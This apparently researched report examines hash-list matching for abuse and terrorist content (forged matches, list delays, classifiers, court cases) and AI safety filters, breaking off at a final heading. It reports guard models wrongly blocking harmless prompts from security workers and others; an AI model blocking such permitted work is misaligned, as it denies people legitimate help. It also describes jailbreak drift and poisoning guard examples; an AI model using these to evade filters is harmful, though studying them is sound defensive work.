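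Companies' public descriptions of hash matching have not changed much. In April 2026, experts from Microsoft, Google and Snap explained it in a webinar for the Tech Coalition, whose published summary calls the method quick and accurate and does not discuss forged matches. Microsoft has been more guarded about using perceptual hashes to tell authentic media from AI-generated media. In its report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) concluded that fingerprinting with these hashes cannot provide high-confidence validation, though they thought it valuable for manual forensic work in high-risk cases. Proving where a picture came from is harder than recognising a listed one, but the same caution applies to both, and a match is best treated as a lead for a person to check.

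### What stands between a forged match and an innocent user

Carrying out the crime is still difficult, even though the computing is easy. A forger needs a hash from the list the platform uses, and operators share their lists only with approved organisations. Possessing the listed picture is a serious offence in most countries. The forger also has to get the forged picture into the victim's account, where it will still look harmless to anyone who opens it.

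Human review is therefore the strongest protection. All five companies that reported to the European Commission said that trained staff audit what their matching tools flag, though the Commission does not say whether staff look at every match. But nobody opened Wilson's four attachments before the police did, so if they had been forgeries, a police officer would have been the first to find out.

Review can also harm the user, because a stranger sees a private picture and the user may be locked out of an account while waiting for a decision. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out that this can damage someone's reputation and cut them off from their data even if the company later restores the account. Many forged matches could also delay reviewers' work on real abuse, even if none of them incriminated anybody.

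**A second hash** of a different kind makes forgery harder, because the altered picture has to match on both. McKeown and Buchanan cite earlier research in which forgeries aimed at a conventional function did not work well against a neural-network one, or vice versa. A second hash would also reduce accidental matches. If each function falsely matched one harmless upload in a million, and their errors were unrelated, both would falsely match only one in a trillion. In practice the errors overlap, since many functions make mistakes on portraits and near-blank pictures. Requiring a match on both also loses some real matches. If two functions each matched 95% of listed copies but missed different ones, only about 90% would match on both.

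Secret lists help only while they stay secret. Some governments want messaging services to use client-side scanning, which checks pictures on users' own devices before encryption. Deryck and colleagues warn that this could put large hash databases on every device, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel add that the design of the hash function could not stay secret either.

**A minimum number of matches** protects well against accidental matches. Under the plan that Apple withdrew, an account would have needed about 30 matches before anyone reviewed it, and Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion a year. If each photograph had a one in 10,000 chance of a false match, someone with 10,000 photographs would have one false match on average. The chance of 30 false matches would be less than one in 10³² if the errors were independent. They are not fully independent,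 because a person's album may contain dozens of similar portraits. A minimum also protects less well against a forger, who can make more than one picture, and it lets someone who shares a single abuse image go unreported.

Better hash functions could reduce false matches, but researchers have not yet found one that meets every need. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say longer hashes would make accidental matches rarer but would reveal more about the original picture. They see a much harder open problem in designing a function that withstands a forger who knows how it works. Microsoft continues to update PhotoDNA but has not published tests showing how much its false matches have fallen.

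No public record shows anyone using a forged match against a real person. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel mention cases in which false flags had severe consequences, but do not present any as forgeries. This lack of known cases is only modest evidence that none have occurred, because a user who loses an account seldom learns which entry was involved, and a company whose reviewers reject a strange match has no duty to publish it. Forgery has also become quick and easy only very recently, so we can infer little from the years before 2026 about how often people will attempt it now.

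## What do the lists miss because the material is new or the list is old?

A known-bad list can only match material that someone has already found, judged and passed to the platform. New abuse images get through until that happens, and so do old ones if the platform's copy of the list is out of date or in a format its software can't read. A platform that relied on the IWF's list alone would have let through each of the 317,101 images and videos added in 2025 until it received the entry for that file. The additions averaged about 870 a day and made up a tenth of the list by the end of the year.

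### From discovery to a working entry

A file can't be added to a list until somebody finds it, which can take years. In the summary of its 2025 report, the IWF (2026) described adults who ask for help because indecent pictures from their teens have appeared publicly online. Police sometimes find pictures before they are posted. Some pictures in the UK's Child Abuse Image Database have never appeared online, and the IWF hashes those too, so that they match the first time anyone posts them.

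Hotlines then have to pass on what they find. INHOPE does not measure how long hashes take to be listed, but it does measure how long web addresses take to move through its network. In 2025 hotlines sent 53% of addresses to the police within a day, down from 72% in 2024, and the share that took more than a week rose from 4% to 23%. Hosting companies received 76% of addresses on the same day, but 69% of removals still took more than a week, which left time for people to copy the files and post them elsewhere. INHOPE links the slowdown in police reports to the growing use of forums and to uncooperative hosts. It warns that hotlines record these dates by hand and treat the task as a low priority, so the real times may be shorter.

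Next, a person has to look at the material. According to the IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, the organisation has 17 analysts who search for material, 14 assessors who grade it and five people who check the grading. In 2025 they assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from the police database alone. If the 14 assessors did all of this, they graded an average of about 43,000 files each. A significant proportion of the files were lawful, or the assessor could not be certain that they showed a child. Confirming an older teenager's age with the police or another hotline can lengthen the wait. In 2021 the IWF also required three trained people to assess each image before listing it.

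The IWF's software creates the hash automatically once the assessor has finished. Exact duplicates need no second assessment, but a copy that differs by one pixel counts as a new image. Some of the 317,101 additions may therefore be altered copies of pictures already on the list.

Releasing and downloading new entries adds a delay that varies by platform. The developers of Hasher-Matcher-Actioner aim to start matching a new entry within ten minutes, but a company that fetched the IWF's list once a month would be missing about 13,000 entries on average, at the rate entries were added in 2025.

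The platform must also decide whether to check what its users have already uploaded. If it checks only new uploads, a copy posted the day before its entry was added to the list stays up until somebody reports it or shares it again. A platform with an up-to-date list can therefore still host thousands of older copies. Checking old material takes little computation if the platform kept a hash of every file, and far more if it has to open and hash them all again.

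None of the list operators appears to publish the total time from a file's discovery to a working entry. They could measure most of it, since they know when they received the file and when they released its hash.

### Formats that do not convert

Platforms use different hash functions, and nobody can convert one kind of hash into another. Each function discards most of the file and keeps different information about it, so creating an entry in a new format requires running the new function on the original file.

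The Tech Coalition started its Video Hash Interoperability Project in March 2022 to deal with this. NCMEC and Thorn, a US non-profit that builds detection software, began by rehashing more than 220,000 known abuse videos into formats that work with Google's and Meta's systems. The project hashed 435,000 videos in 2025, including a backlog from earlier years, which brought the total to more than 784,000. Fewer than half of these had the new hashes when that year began. Google and Meta could not have used these hashes to recognise the backlog videos until the project hashed them, though they may have had their own hashes for some of them.

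Other companies have larger gaps. In the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*, 37 of the 57 members that answered a survey used PhotoDNA and 13 used PDQ. Thirteen had no video hashing, down from 17 the year before. Few had adopted TMK+PDQF, the video format that Facebook released for free in 2019. Members can use several tools at once, but a company that runs only PDQ cannot match content against an entry that exists only as a PhotoDNA hash.

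Operators have a reason to move from PhotoDNA to another hash function now that researchers can forge PhotoDNA matches in minutes, but the new hashes would have to be made from the original files. NCMEC could rehash the files it holds. Many of GIFCT's members could not, because they delete their copies. StopNCII and Take It Down never had the pictures, so every user would have to submit new hashes.

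An operator without the original can still convert an entry to the new hash function if someone posts the listed file again, because the match gives the platform a copy to hash. Until then, it has to drop the entry or run the old function alongside the new one, which keeps the old function's weaknesses in use.

### Old copies and partial coverage

A platform still using the IWF's end-of-2024 list a year later would have lacked about a tenth of the current entries. It would also have kept any mistakes the IWF had since removed. A company that had stopped updating its copy of NCMEC's list, or that downloaded only additions, could have continued to match the files that NCMEC deleted from the list after the Concentrix audit.

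Companies also leave parts of their services unchecked. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, requires eight companies to report every six months. When it announced the first results in August 2025, in *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts to tackle the growing scourge*, eSafety reported that Apple, Discord, Google and Microsoft each left some part of their services without hash matching. eSafety saw better detection of known material in the next round. In a separate inquiry into terrorism, eSafety found that WhatsApp had launched its Channels feature, which is not end-to-end encrypted, without matching posts against known terrorist content.

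Regulatory pressure can close such gaps. Some file-sharing services adopted perceptual hash matching after Ofcom took enforcement action. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced tougher rules in November.

The IWF can learn how companies use its list from its *Hash List Global Deployment Audit*, a form that every company with a licence for the list must complete. Companies report how they download and store the list, which platforms and products use it, at what point they scan files and block matches, and in which countries they use it. They also answer questions about their users.

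Despite its name, the form is a questionnaire companies fill in about themselves. The IWF tells them that the information on users could be useful for its annual impact report, but it does not appear to have published the answers. The public knows only that 54 members subscribed to the hash lists in 2025. Even anonymous totals would help, such as the number of subscribers that check every product that accepts pictures, or the number that search old uploads when new entries arrive.

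### Entries that outlive their reason

Entries on lists of terrorist content or intimate pictures can stop being justified. If the UN took a group off its sanctions list, videos that GIFCT's members had listed only because that group made them would no longer meet the rule for listing. An adult who submitted an intimate picture to StopNCII might later choose to publish it. The software can't detect either change, so someone has to remember why the entry was added.

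Old entries may lack details that companies would use to sort them. The IWF created some of its hashes before it could record the type of sexual activity in an image, so a company could not sort those hashes by that label.

Old decisions can also become too lenient when the rules widen. In October 2025 the IWF began grading some lawful images as "exploitative", including pictures of a known victim and pictures of someone who is probably, but not certainly, a child. Staff went back to images they had earlier judged lawful, and by the end of the year they had placed more than 72,000 images in the category. The IWF uses the category internally for now but intends to share it with companies. If it does, platforms will need to treat the new entries differently from the rest of the list, because a match to a lawful picture would not justify an accusation of crime.

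### Pictures that exist only once

Matching saves work because the same pictures keep coming back. If people post one picture 1,000 times and its entry reaches every platform after the 50th posting, one assessment can stop the remaining 950 copies. If they instead generate 1,000 different pictures and post each once, assessors have to look at all 1,000, and the resulting entries don't block any copies.

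A hash list entry can only stop postings made after it takes effect. If a picture is posted only once, its entry stops nothing, however quickly the operator works. Image generators weaken hash lists because they make it easy to produce pictures that are each posted only a few times.

The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 4,586 realistic AI-generated images in 2025, still only about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images recorded that year. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) shows AI-generated videos increasing faster, rising from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, about 5% of the 63,682 abuse videos confirmed that year.

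The IWF found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 for the half-year and 4,512 for 2025, though the IWF's annual report gives a slightly higher total for 2025. Using either 2025 total, analysts were finding these images at more than two and a half times the previous year's monthly rate. The 2026 figure excludes video, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026).

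These numbers cover only what the IWF's analysts found, and the IWF warns against treating them as a measure of how common the material is worldwide. They are probably also too low, because analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only when they already know the victim it depicts. They may record a generated picture of an unfamiliar child as a photograph.

Generated images circulate, and the IWF adds the realistic ones to its list so that later copies will match. But analysts have seen people generate large sets of pictures of the same child. Listing one picture from a set would not catch another with a different pose or background, because perceptual hashing doesn't identify faces.

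Some of the new images show real children who never posed for them. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed someone had faked a sexual picture of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these pictures may not have been made with AI. The children used Report Remove, a service that lets the IWF assess and hash a picture, perhaps before it has spread widely. A list can still help with these pictures, because a blackmailer or a classmate may post the same fake many times.

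AI developers who check training images against a list face the same limit, since they can remove only the abuse images that somebody has already listed.

### Classifiers for unseen material

The usual remedy is a classifier, which scores each new file for how likely it is to show abuse. The system flags files that score above a threshold set by the operator. Among the Tech Coalition's members, the number using image classifiers rose from 13 in 2022 to 41 in 2025, and the number using video classifiers rose from 4 to 32, though some of that growth came from new members. eSafety (2025) found that most of the services it examined used tools to detect new material, but its *Periodic notice Report 2* found that some providers still did not.

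The Tech Coalition's report counts the companies that use classifiers but gives no error rates. A much-quoted figure comes from Thorn, which makes one of these classifiers. The European Commission's impact assessment for its proposed 2022 regulation on child sexual abuse repeated a claim that Thorn's classifier could run at a precision of 99.9%, meaning that 999 of every 1,000 files it flagged would be abuse images.

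Precision depends heavily on the mix of files, so a figure from one setting may not hold in another. At the rate that Microsoft's reports suggest, a billion uploads would include about 2,700 copies of known abuse images. If those make up about 90% of all abuse imagery, as Google estimates for its own reports, the billion would also contain roughly 300 new abuse images. A classifier that caught 80% of those would find 240. The number of harmless files it flagged along with them would depend on its false positive rate:

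| Harmless files wrongly flagged | False flags per billion uploads | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 2.3% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 71% |

Suppose a developer tested a classifier on a collection in which half the files were abuse images, and it caught 80% of them with 99.9% precision. It would have wrongly flagged about one harmless file in 1,250. At the same rates, it would produce about 800,000 false flags and 240 correct ones on the billion uploads above. An operator can reduce false flags by raising the score required for a flag, but the classifier will then miss more abuse.

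A larger share of the flags will be correct if the platform runs the classifier only where abuse is more likely, such as on accounts that other users have reported. If one file in 1,000 from those accounts were a new abuse image, about half of the same classifier's flags would be correct. But the platform would miss abusers whom nobody suspects.

The EU institutions have been arguing over a similar choice. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reported that the Council and the Parliament disagreed over whether services could choose to scan all users or would have to scan only suspects. In March 2026 Parliament rejected the automated assessment of unknown material by a single vote, according to the anti-scanning campaigner Patrick Breyer, quoted in a later update to *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025).

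Parliament later softened its position on the temporary exemption for voluntary scanning. It had wanted scanning to require court approval, but accepted that this would be hard to impose and asked only that the law exclude encrypted messages, according to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*. For the planned permanent rules, *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) lists two questions that were still open in late November: whether voluntary scanning may cover new material and grooming, and whether detection should require specific targets and a judge's approval. Negotiators are due to meet again on 8 December.

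A strong argument for scanning for new material is that a new image may show abuse that is still going on, while a listed one may be decades old. eSafety adds that these tools alert companies to users committing crimes on their services. The objection is that a classifier's flag is weaker evidence than a match. When a file matches a list, someone has at least judged the listed picture. No one has judged a file that a classifier flags, and it might be a parent's photograph of a toddler in the bath or a picture of an adult who looks young.

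A person should therefore look at a file flagged by a classifier before the company reports anyone, even if the company sends hash matches to the authorities without review. This exposes some private pictures to a stranger, which is a good reason to keep false flags low. Once a reviewer confirms that a file shows abuse, the company can hash it and add the hash to a shared list, as Google does with images it finds for the first time. The classifier helps find new material sooner, and other platforms can then match later copies without judging the picture themselves.

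## Do the filters on AI systems share these weaknesses?

Filters on AI systems share these weaknesses, and a wrong example can be harder to remove from an AI filter than from a hash list. Many AI companies run a filter that reads each prompt, and sometimes each answer, and blocks requests for help with things like weapons or malicious software. The filter relies on examples of bad prompts, so it has the same problems as a known-bad list. Some examples have the wrong label, some harmless prompts resemble bad ones, and the examples become outdated as people find new ways to misuse AI. AI companies also use ordinary hash lists to check pictures, and one such check, at Amazon in 2025, produced more than a million false matches.

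### Three ways to reuse a bad prompt

The simplest filters use signature rules, which are patterns of characters that a program searches for, such as a sentence that many users have copied from the same web page. These rules take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they tend to miss a text once somebody rewords it, much as a cryptographic hash no longer matches a picture once somebody resizes it.

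A retrieval filter compares the meaning of a new prompt with the meaning of stored examples. It does this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers that nobody can easily interpret one by one. For illustration, suppose that each has only two, the first rising with talk of computers and the second with talk of violence:

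| Text | Stored as | Embedding | Distance from the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill a frozen program?" | (new prompt) | (7, 4) | |
| "How do I restart my laptop?" | safe | (9, 1) | 3.6 |
| A request for help attacking someone | unsafe | (1, 9) | 7.8 |

The distance is the length of a straight line between two points. For the laptop question it is √((7 − 9)² + (4 − 1)²) = √13, or about 3.6. The closest example is safe, so a filter that copied its label would let the new prompt through.

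A cruder embedding model might react mainly to the word "kill" and place the same prompt at (3, 7). The prompt would then be 8.5 from the laptop question and 2.8 from the violent request, so the filter would block it. The operator could correct this by storing "How do I kill a process?" as a safe example. If the cruder model placed that question at (3, 6), it would be 1 away from the prompt and become the closest match.

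*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate filter of this kind, built at Meta. The filter retrieves the two closest safe examples and the two closest unsafe ones from a library and gives all four to a language model, which makes the decision. An operator can change the library and see the effect within minutes or hours, while retraining a model usually takes days or weeks.

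Developers train a guard model on labelled examples to judge new prompts without looking them up in a database. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard all work this way. The finished model has no entry that an operator can delete, so someone who finds a wrong example has to correct it and retrain the model, or add a separate exception.

### When the label is wrong

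To test how much their filter relies on its library, Chen and colleagues reversed the label on all 7,050 examples and removed the written explanations. The filter then labelled 99.49% of safe prompts unsafe, although it had classified almost all of them correctly before. It changed its classification from unsafe to safe on only 12.29% of the unsafe prompts. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the safety training of the underlying language model.

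Real mistakes are rarer than that, and a single wrong label would usually be retrieved along with correct ones. But the test suggests that a harmless prompt stored as unsafe will do more damage than a harmful prompt stored as safe, because the language model resists only the second kind of mistake.

Wrong labels also turn up in the collections that researchers use to train and test filters. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which AI agents argue over whether a text breaks a written policy, and report that it found some wrong or inconsistent labels in existing benchmarks. Some of these may reflect different definitions of harm rather than labelling mistakes. But people also disagree when they share a definition. Three people labelled a set of chatbot answers for the same project under one written safety policy, and their kappa was 0.786, which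 is higher than the Dutch police reviewers' when they worked blind but well short of full agreement.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces a guard model of that name, reports a similar problem in test data. The model's developers re-examined 1,420 cases in which a guard seemed to have made a mistake. The label was wrong in 731 cases (51.5%), the guard was wrong in 648, and 41 were debatable. The developers had an interest in blaming the labels. They also looked only at apparent mistakes, so 51.5% is not the share of wrong labels in the whole test.

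When the guard flagged a text labelled safe, it was nearly always wrong, so most of the wrong labels must have marked harmless texts as harmful. Training a guard to score better on that test would teach it to block more harmless texts.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

A security engineer asks about attacks, a nurse asks about overdoses and a novelist asks about murder, and all three use the vocabulary of people with worse intentions. Researchers measure how filters treat such prompts with collections of harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used one called NotInject, which contains harmless prompts with phrases typical of attempts to manipulate an AI system. The researchers grouped the prompts by the number of suspicious phrases and counted how many each guard wrongly flagged:

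| Guard model | One phrase | Three phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.77% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% |

Each group had about 113 prompts, so Granite's errors rose from 2 to 12. LLaDA-Guard is the researchers' own model. Errors rose for the other three guards, which suggests that they react partly to the words themselves, as the cruder embedding model did with "kill".

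Other tests found error rates in the same range. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 22 of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection designed to provoke excessive refusals, and 11 of 805 ordinary instructions. Two other detectors rejected almost none but let more attacks through. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its own guard wrongly flagged 4.80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection that includes questions about killing computer processes.

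At the 1.37% rate for ordinary instructions, a service would block about 13,700 of every million harmless prompts. A user whose prompt is blocked usually loses one answer, which is a much smaller harm than being reported to the police. But the same people are blocked repeatedly, because someone who works in security or medicine will keep asking the kinds of question that filters misjudge.

Tests of the same guards can also give conflicting results. ShieldGemma made no errors on NotInject, but *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 guards on prompts, reasoning and answers, found that the ShieldGemma models and an older Llama Guard wrongly blocked large amounts of safe content. This may be partly because of how testers set up the guard. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, gave the smallest ShieldGemma model the same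 prompts with seven different sets of instructions, and its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. The wording of the instructions affects a guard much as a match threshold affects a hash list, and an operator may not realise that it matters.

### Prompts the filter has not seen

Known examples are easier for a filter than new ones. Young tested ten guards on about 1,300 prompts from public collections and on 145 that nobody had published. All the guards whose results Young split in this way did worse on the new prompts:

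| Guard model | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

The new prompts were nearly all harmful, while the public ones included hundreds of harmless conversations, but that difference does not explain the drop. Young's overall figures imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones. The guards may have seen the public prompts in training, or the new prompts may be harder. Young wrote the new prompts to be difficult, and accepts that this could have favoured styles expected to succeed. The guard with the smallest drop was also one of the weakest on the public prompts, so a small drop does not by itself show that a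 guard is good.

Two guards sometimes answered a harmful request instead of judging it, which a hash list can't do. Nemotron-Safety-8B, made by NVIDIA, did this in 13.6% of its responses. Young tested only guards that anyone can download, because commercial providers' terms of service restrict this kind of testing. The filters that protect the most widely used chatbots may do better or worse.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even sharper drop. A widely used detector scored a perfect 1 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0 on 200 prompts that were new to it, meaning it correctly flagged none of the harmful ones. The researchers attribute this to memorisation. Another possible explanation is that the detector was built to recognise attempts to manipulate an AI system, while many of the 200 prompts ask directly for something harmful. Those prompts came from JailbreakBench, which Young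 counts among the public collections, so prompts that are new to one filter may not be new to another.

A filter that starts well gets worse if nobody updates it. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected 3,900 attempts to get round chatbots' safety training and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. The share of attempts it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

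Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on its own labels. With the detector set to flag one harmless prompt in 1,000, this cut the share of misuse attempts it missed from 4% to 0.3%, and it worked as well as having people label every prompt. The method relies on misuse changing gradually, because a detector that fails to recognise a completely new attempt will label it harmless and then learn from that label. The test also assumed that nobody was adapting to the detector.

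Another assumption was that the correct label for a prompt never changes. But companies change their rules, and the correct label can differ between two products at the same time. Suleymanov and colleagues give the example of a health company that wants its chatbot to offer general wellness advice but refuse to diagnose. A guard trained to refuse medical questions would block both. Its training examples may have been correct under the rules its developers had in mind, just as a GIFCT entry may have been correct before the UN's list changed.

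### Updating a filter from a few examples

Filters can recover quickly when somebody spots a new kind of misuse. Chen and colleagues tested their filter on a collection unlike the one it was built for, and it scored only 0.229, where 1 means it ranked every unsafe prompt above every safe one. Adding 1,691 new examples to the library raised the score to 0.791 without any retraining. In a test that included altered spellings and spacing, the first 212 examples produced about 60% of the gain. The new examples came from the same collections as the test prompts, so the result shows how fast a filter can learn a kind of misuse that somebody has already found.

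In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of learning from even fewer examples. They gave each filter one example of each of six kinds of attempt to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, and had an AI model write about 1,000 variations on each kind. Retraining a guard model on these cut the success rate of similar attempts by 99.6%, and of modified versions by 93.6%. Signature rules cut the success rate of similar attempts more than fifteenfold, but lost more of their effect when the attempts were modified. A filter that showed the guard the five closest stored examples held up better than the rules.

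Every method made the system refuse more harmless prompts, with the smallest increase for the retrained guard. Peng and colleagues considered the increase acceptable, but their harmless prompts came from real ChatGPT conversations from which automatic tools had already removed inappropriate content. That sample probably contains few of the questions about crime, drugs or security that filters tend to misjudge, so people who ask those questions could see a larger increase in refusals.

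Fast updating also creates a security risk. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that tampering with 1% of the training examples in a system of this kind could make the guard flag up to 100% of chosen harmless prompts or miss up to 96% of harmful ones. Unlike a forged hash match, which affects one file at a time, a tampered example can change how the filter treats everybody's prompts. A routine accuracy test might miss a change that affects only certain prompts. Somebody would have to review the examples themselves, which would reduce the speed that made the method attractive.

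Anthropic's approach starts from written rules instead of known attempts. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company writes a description of harmful and permitted content, called a constitution, and uses it to generate many training examples, including harmless ones to limit false alarms. One classifier checks prompts and another checks the chatbot's answer as it appears. When a new threat emerges, staff can revise the rules and generate new examples.

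Training a filter on examples generated from written rules makes it less dependent on somebody having already found a particular bad prompt, which is the main limit of any known-bad list. It also makes the rules a likely source of error. If a rule about chemistry is too broad, the mistake will run through every example generated from it, and a reviewer who checks a few examples against the rule will find them correct. But a person can read a set of rules far more easily than a million labelled prompts.

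### Abuse images in training data

Developers train image generators on billions of pictures, many copied from the open web. In December 2023 David Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion images, contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images. Developers had already trained image generators on parts of the index. LAION, the non-profit that ran the index, took it offline.

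Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic told Bloomberg that they check training data against hash lists (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, The Star, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg). Google and OpenAI had found suspected abuse material and reported it to NCMEC. Anthropic, which joined GIFCT in 2025, had reported none from its training data. Some companies also check customers' uploads. Amazon's Bedrock, a service through which businesses use AI models, rejects known abuse images and reports the matches.

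Amazon reported far more than anyone else. In a letter to the US senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) gave the figures for 2025:

| Result of scanning AI training data | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected abuse images and videos reported to NCMEC | 1,098,047 |
| Confirmed after human review | 4,376 |
| False positives, since retracted | 1,093,671 |

Only one report in 251 was correct. Amazon had told Bloomberg in January that it used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, so most of the errors were presumably false matches rather than wrong entries in the database. Amazon has not said which hash function or threshold it used.

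Amazon says only that it scanned "billions" of items. If it scanned two billion, about one item in 1,800 was a false match, and if it scanned ten billion, about one in 9,100. Even the lower rate is more than 7,000 times the rough estimate for Microsoft's matching earlier in this report. The companies scanned different material, so the comparison is loose, but it shows how much an operator's choice of threshold can change the error rate.

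A loose threshold is sensible for cleaning training data. Discarding a million harmless pictures from a collection of billions does a developer almost no harm, while keeping one abuse image may harm the victim again. The mistake was to send the same matches to NCMEC without human review. Amazon does have human reviewers verify matches among customers' pictures on Amazon Photos, where it reported 21,437 images in 2025.

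Amazon also has not published how many of the 4,376 confirmed files a stricter threshold would have caught. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether the threshold that produced the million false reports caught any files a stricter one would have missed.

### What NCMEC could do with the reports

NCMEC could do very little with Amazon's reports of CSAM in its AI training data, because Amazon supplied almost no detail. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that the reports did not show where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. NCMEC had told Amazon that the reports were "inactionable". According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024, when it set up a separate channel for these reports, that they would lack this information.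 Amazon also funds NCMEC and has a seat on its board.

Warning that reports will lack detail is different from warning that nearly all of them will be wrong. In January 2026, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn published NCMEC's response to her questions. According to her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, NCMEC said it had learned of the false positives only the week before. The reports had included neither the files nor their hashes, so NCMEC could not have checked the matches, and for a year only Amazon could have found the errors.

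The reports also misled the public. Companies tick a box marked "Generative AI" on NCMEC's form for anything from a fake image to a real one found in training data. NCMEC received 485,000 such reports in the first half of 2025, and *The New York Times* presented them as a flood of AI-generated abuse images. A press release for a US Senate bill repeated the claim. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the reports, or 78%, and none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn blames Amazon for sending reports it knew were unreliable and NCMEC for using the same box for both kinds of case.

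NCMEC received 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before. About 1.1 million of them came from Amazon's training data. According to NCMEC, other companies' scans of training data produced more than 12,000 reports, although McNulty had earlier described their number as "a handful". She said those reports contained enough detail to pass on to the police.

Amazon said in January that it did not have the data for an actionable report, but it has since found web addresses for some of the confirmed files and given them to NCMEC. It has also added filters that it says substantially reduce false positives, and NCMEC noted significant improvements in Amazon's reports in early 2026. Amazon has not published the new error rate.

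## Do police and courts catch a wrong match?

An officer who opens the file will usually catch a false match, but may miss a wrong entry if the picture is borderline. Months can pass before an officer looks, and sometimes nobody at the platform or NCMEC has looked before then. Courts get involved even later, and US judges have mostly argued about whether the officer needed a warrant. No appeals court appears to have examined how many wrong entries a list contains.

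### From the platform to a police desk

A company's report to NCMEC normally includes the file, the user's account details and whether anyone at the company viewed the file. At Google, a trained reviewer sometimes opens a matched file first, and sometimes the software sends the report without that review. In October 2020 the software sent 19 reports about one man's Google Drive, naming about 220 files that no employee had viewed, according to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026). NCMEC's computers forwarded the reports automatically. The first person to check the match was a detective in Washington, who opened three or four of the videos that December.

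NCMEC's analysts often can't close this gap because of a 2016 ruling, *United States v. Ackerman*. AOL's software had matched one picture attached to an email, and NCMEC opened the email and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that NCMEC was a government body or at least acted as the government's agent, so the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches applied to it. As a result, NCMEC, which has the most practice in grading these pictures, can't open a file unless the company has already viewed it or the file was public, and has to pass the others on unchecked.

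In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026), the judges traced another report in detail:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 September 2019 | A user uploads 156 files to Google Drive, and all of them match Google's list within days |
| 23 September 2019 | Google reports all 156, of which a reviewer has opened 31 |
| 29 October 2019 | NCMEC, having opened the same 31, sends the report to the wrong county in Virginia |
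| 16 April 2020 | An investigator there reviews the report |
| 13 May 2020 | That office passes it to the police in Chesapeake, Virginia |
| By 27 May 2020 | A Chesapeake detective opens at least three files that nobody at Google or NCMEC had viewed, and applies for a warrant |
| 12 October 2020 | Police search the home linked to the upload |

A couple lived there with children aged 8 and 13. Officers took ten devices and found nothing on them. The couple's adult son had recently moved to North Carolina, where police later found more than 1,000 illegal files in his apartment. The match was correct, but police first searched the home of people who had done nothing wrong. If the match had been false, the detective's look at the files in May would have been the last easy chance to stop the search.

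Officers have little time to examine each report. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory heard that one detective on a specialist task force may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, or about nine per working day, according to their 2024 report, which the technology news site Techdirt quotes at length. Police choose which reports to pursue largely on intuition. One officer often received reports about accounts that he believed hackers had taken over, but felt obliged to investigate the original owners anyway. The platform had supplied the dates of password changes without saying that it suspected a takeover. Staff at some platforms avoid sharing such suspicions in case they are wrong.

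### What police find when they open the reports

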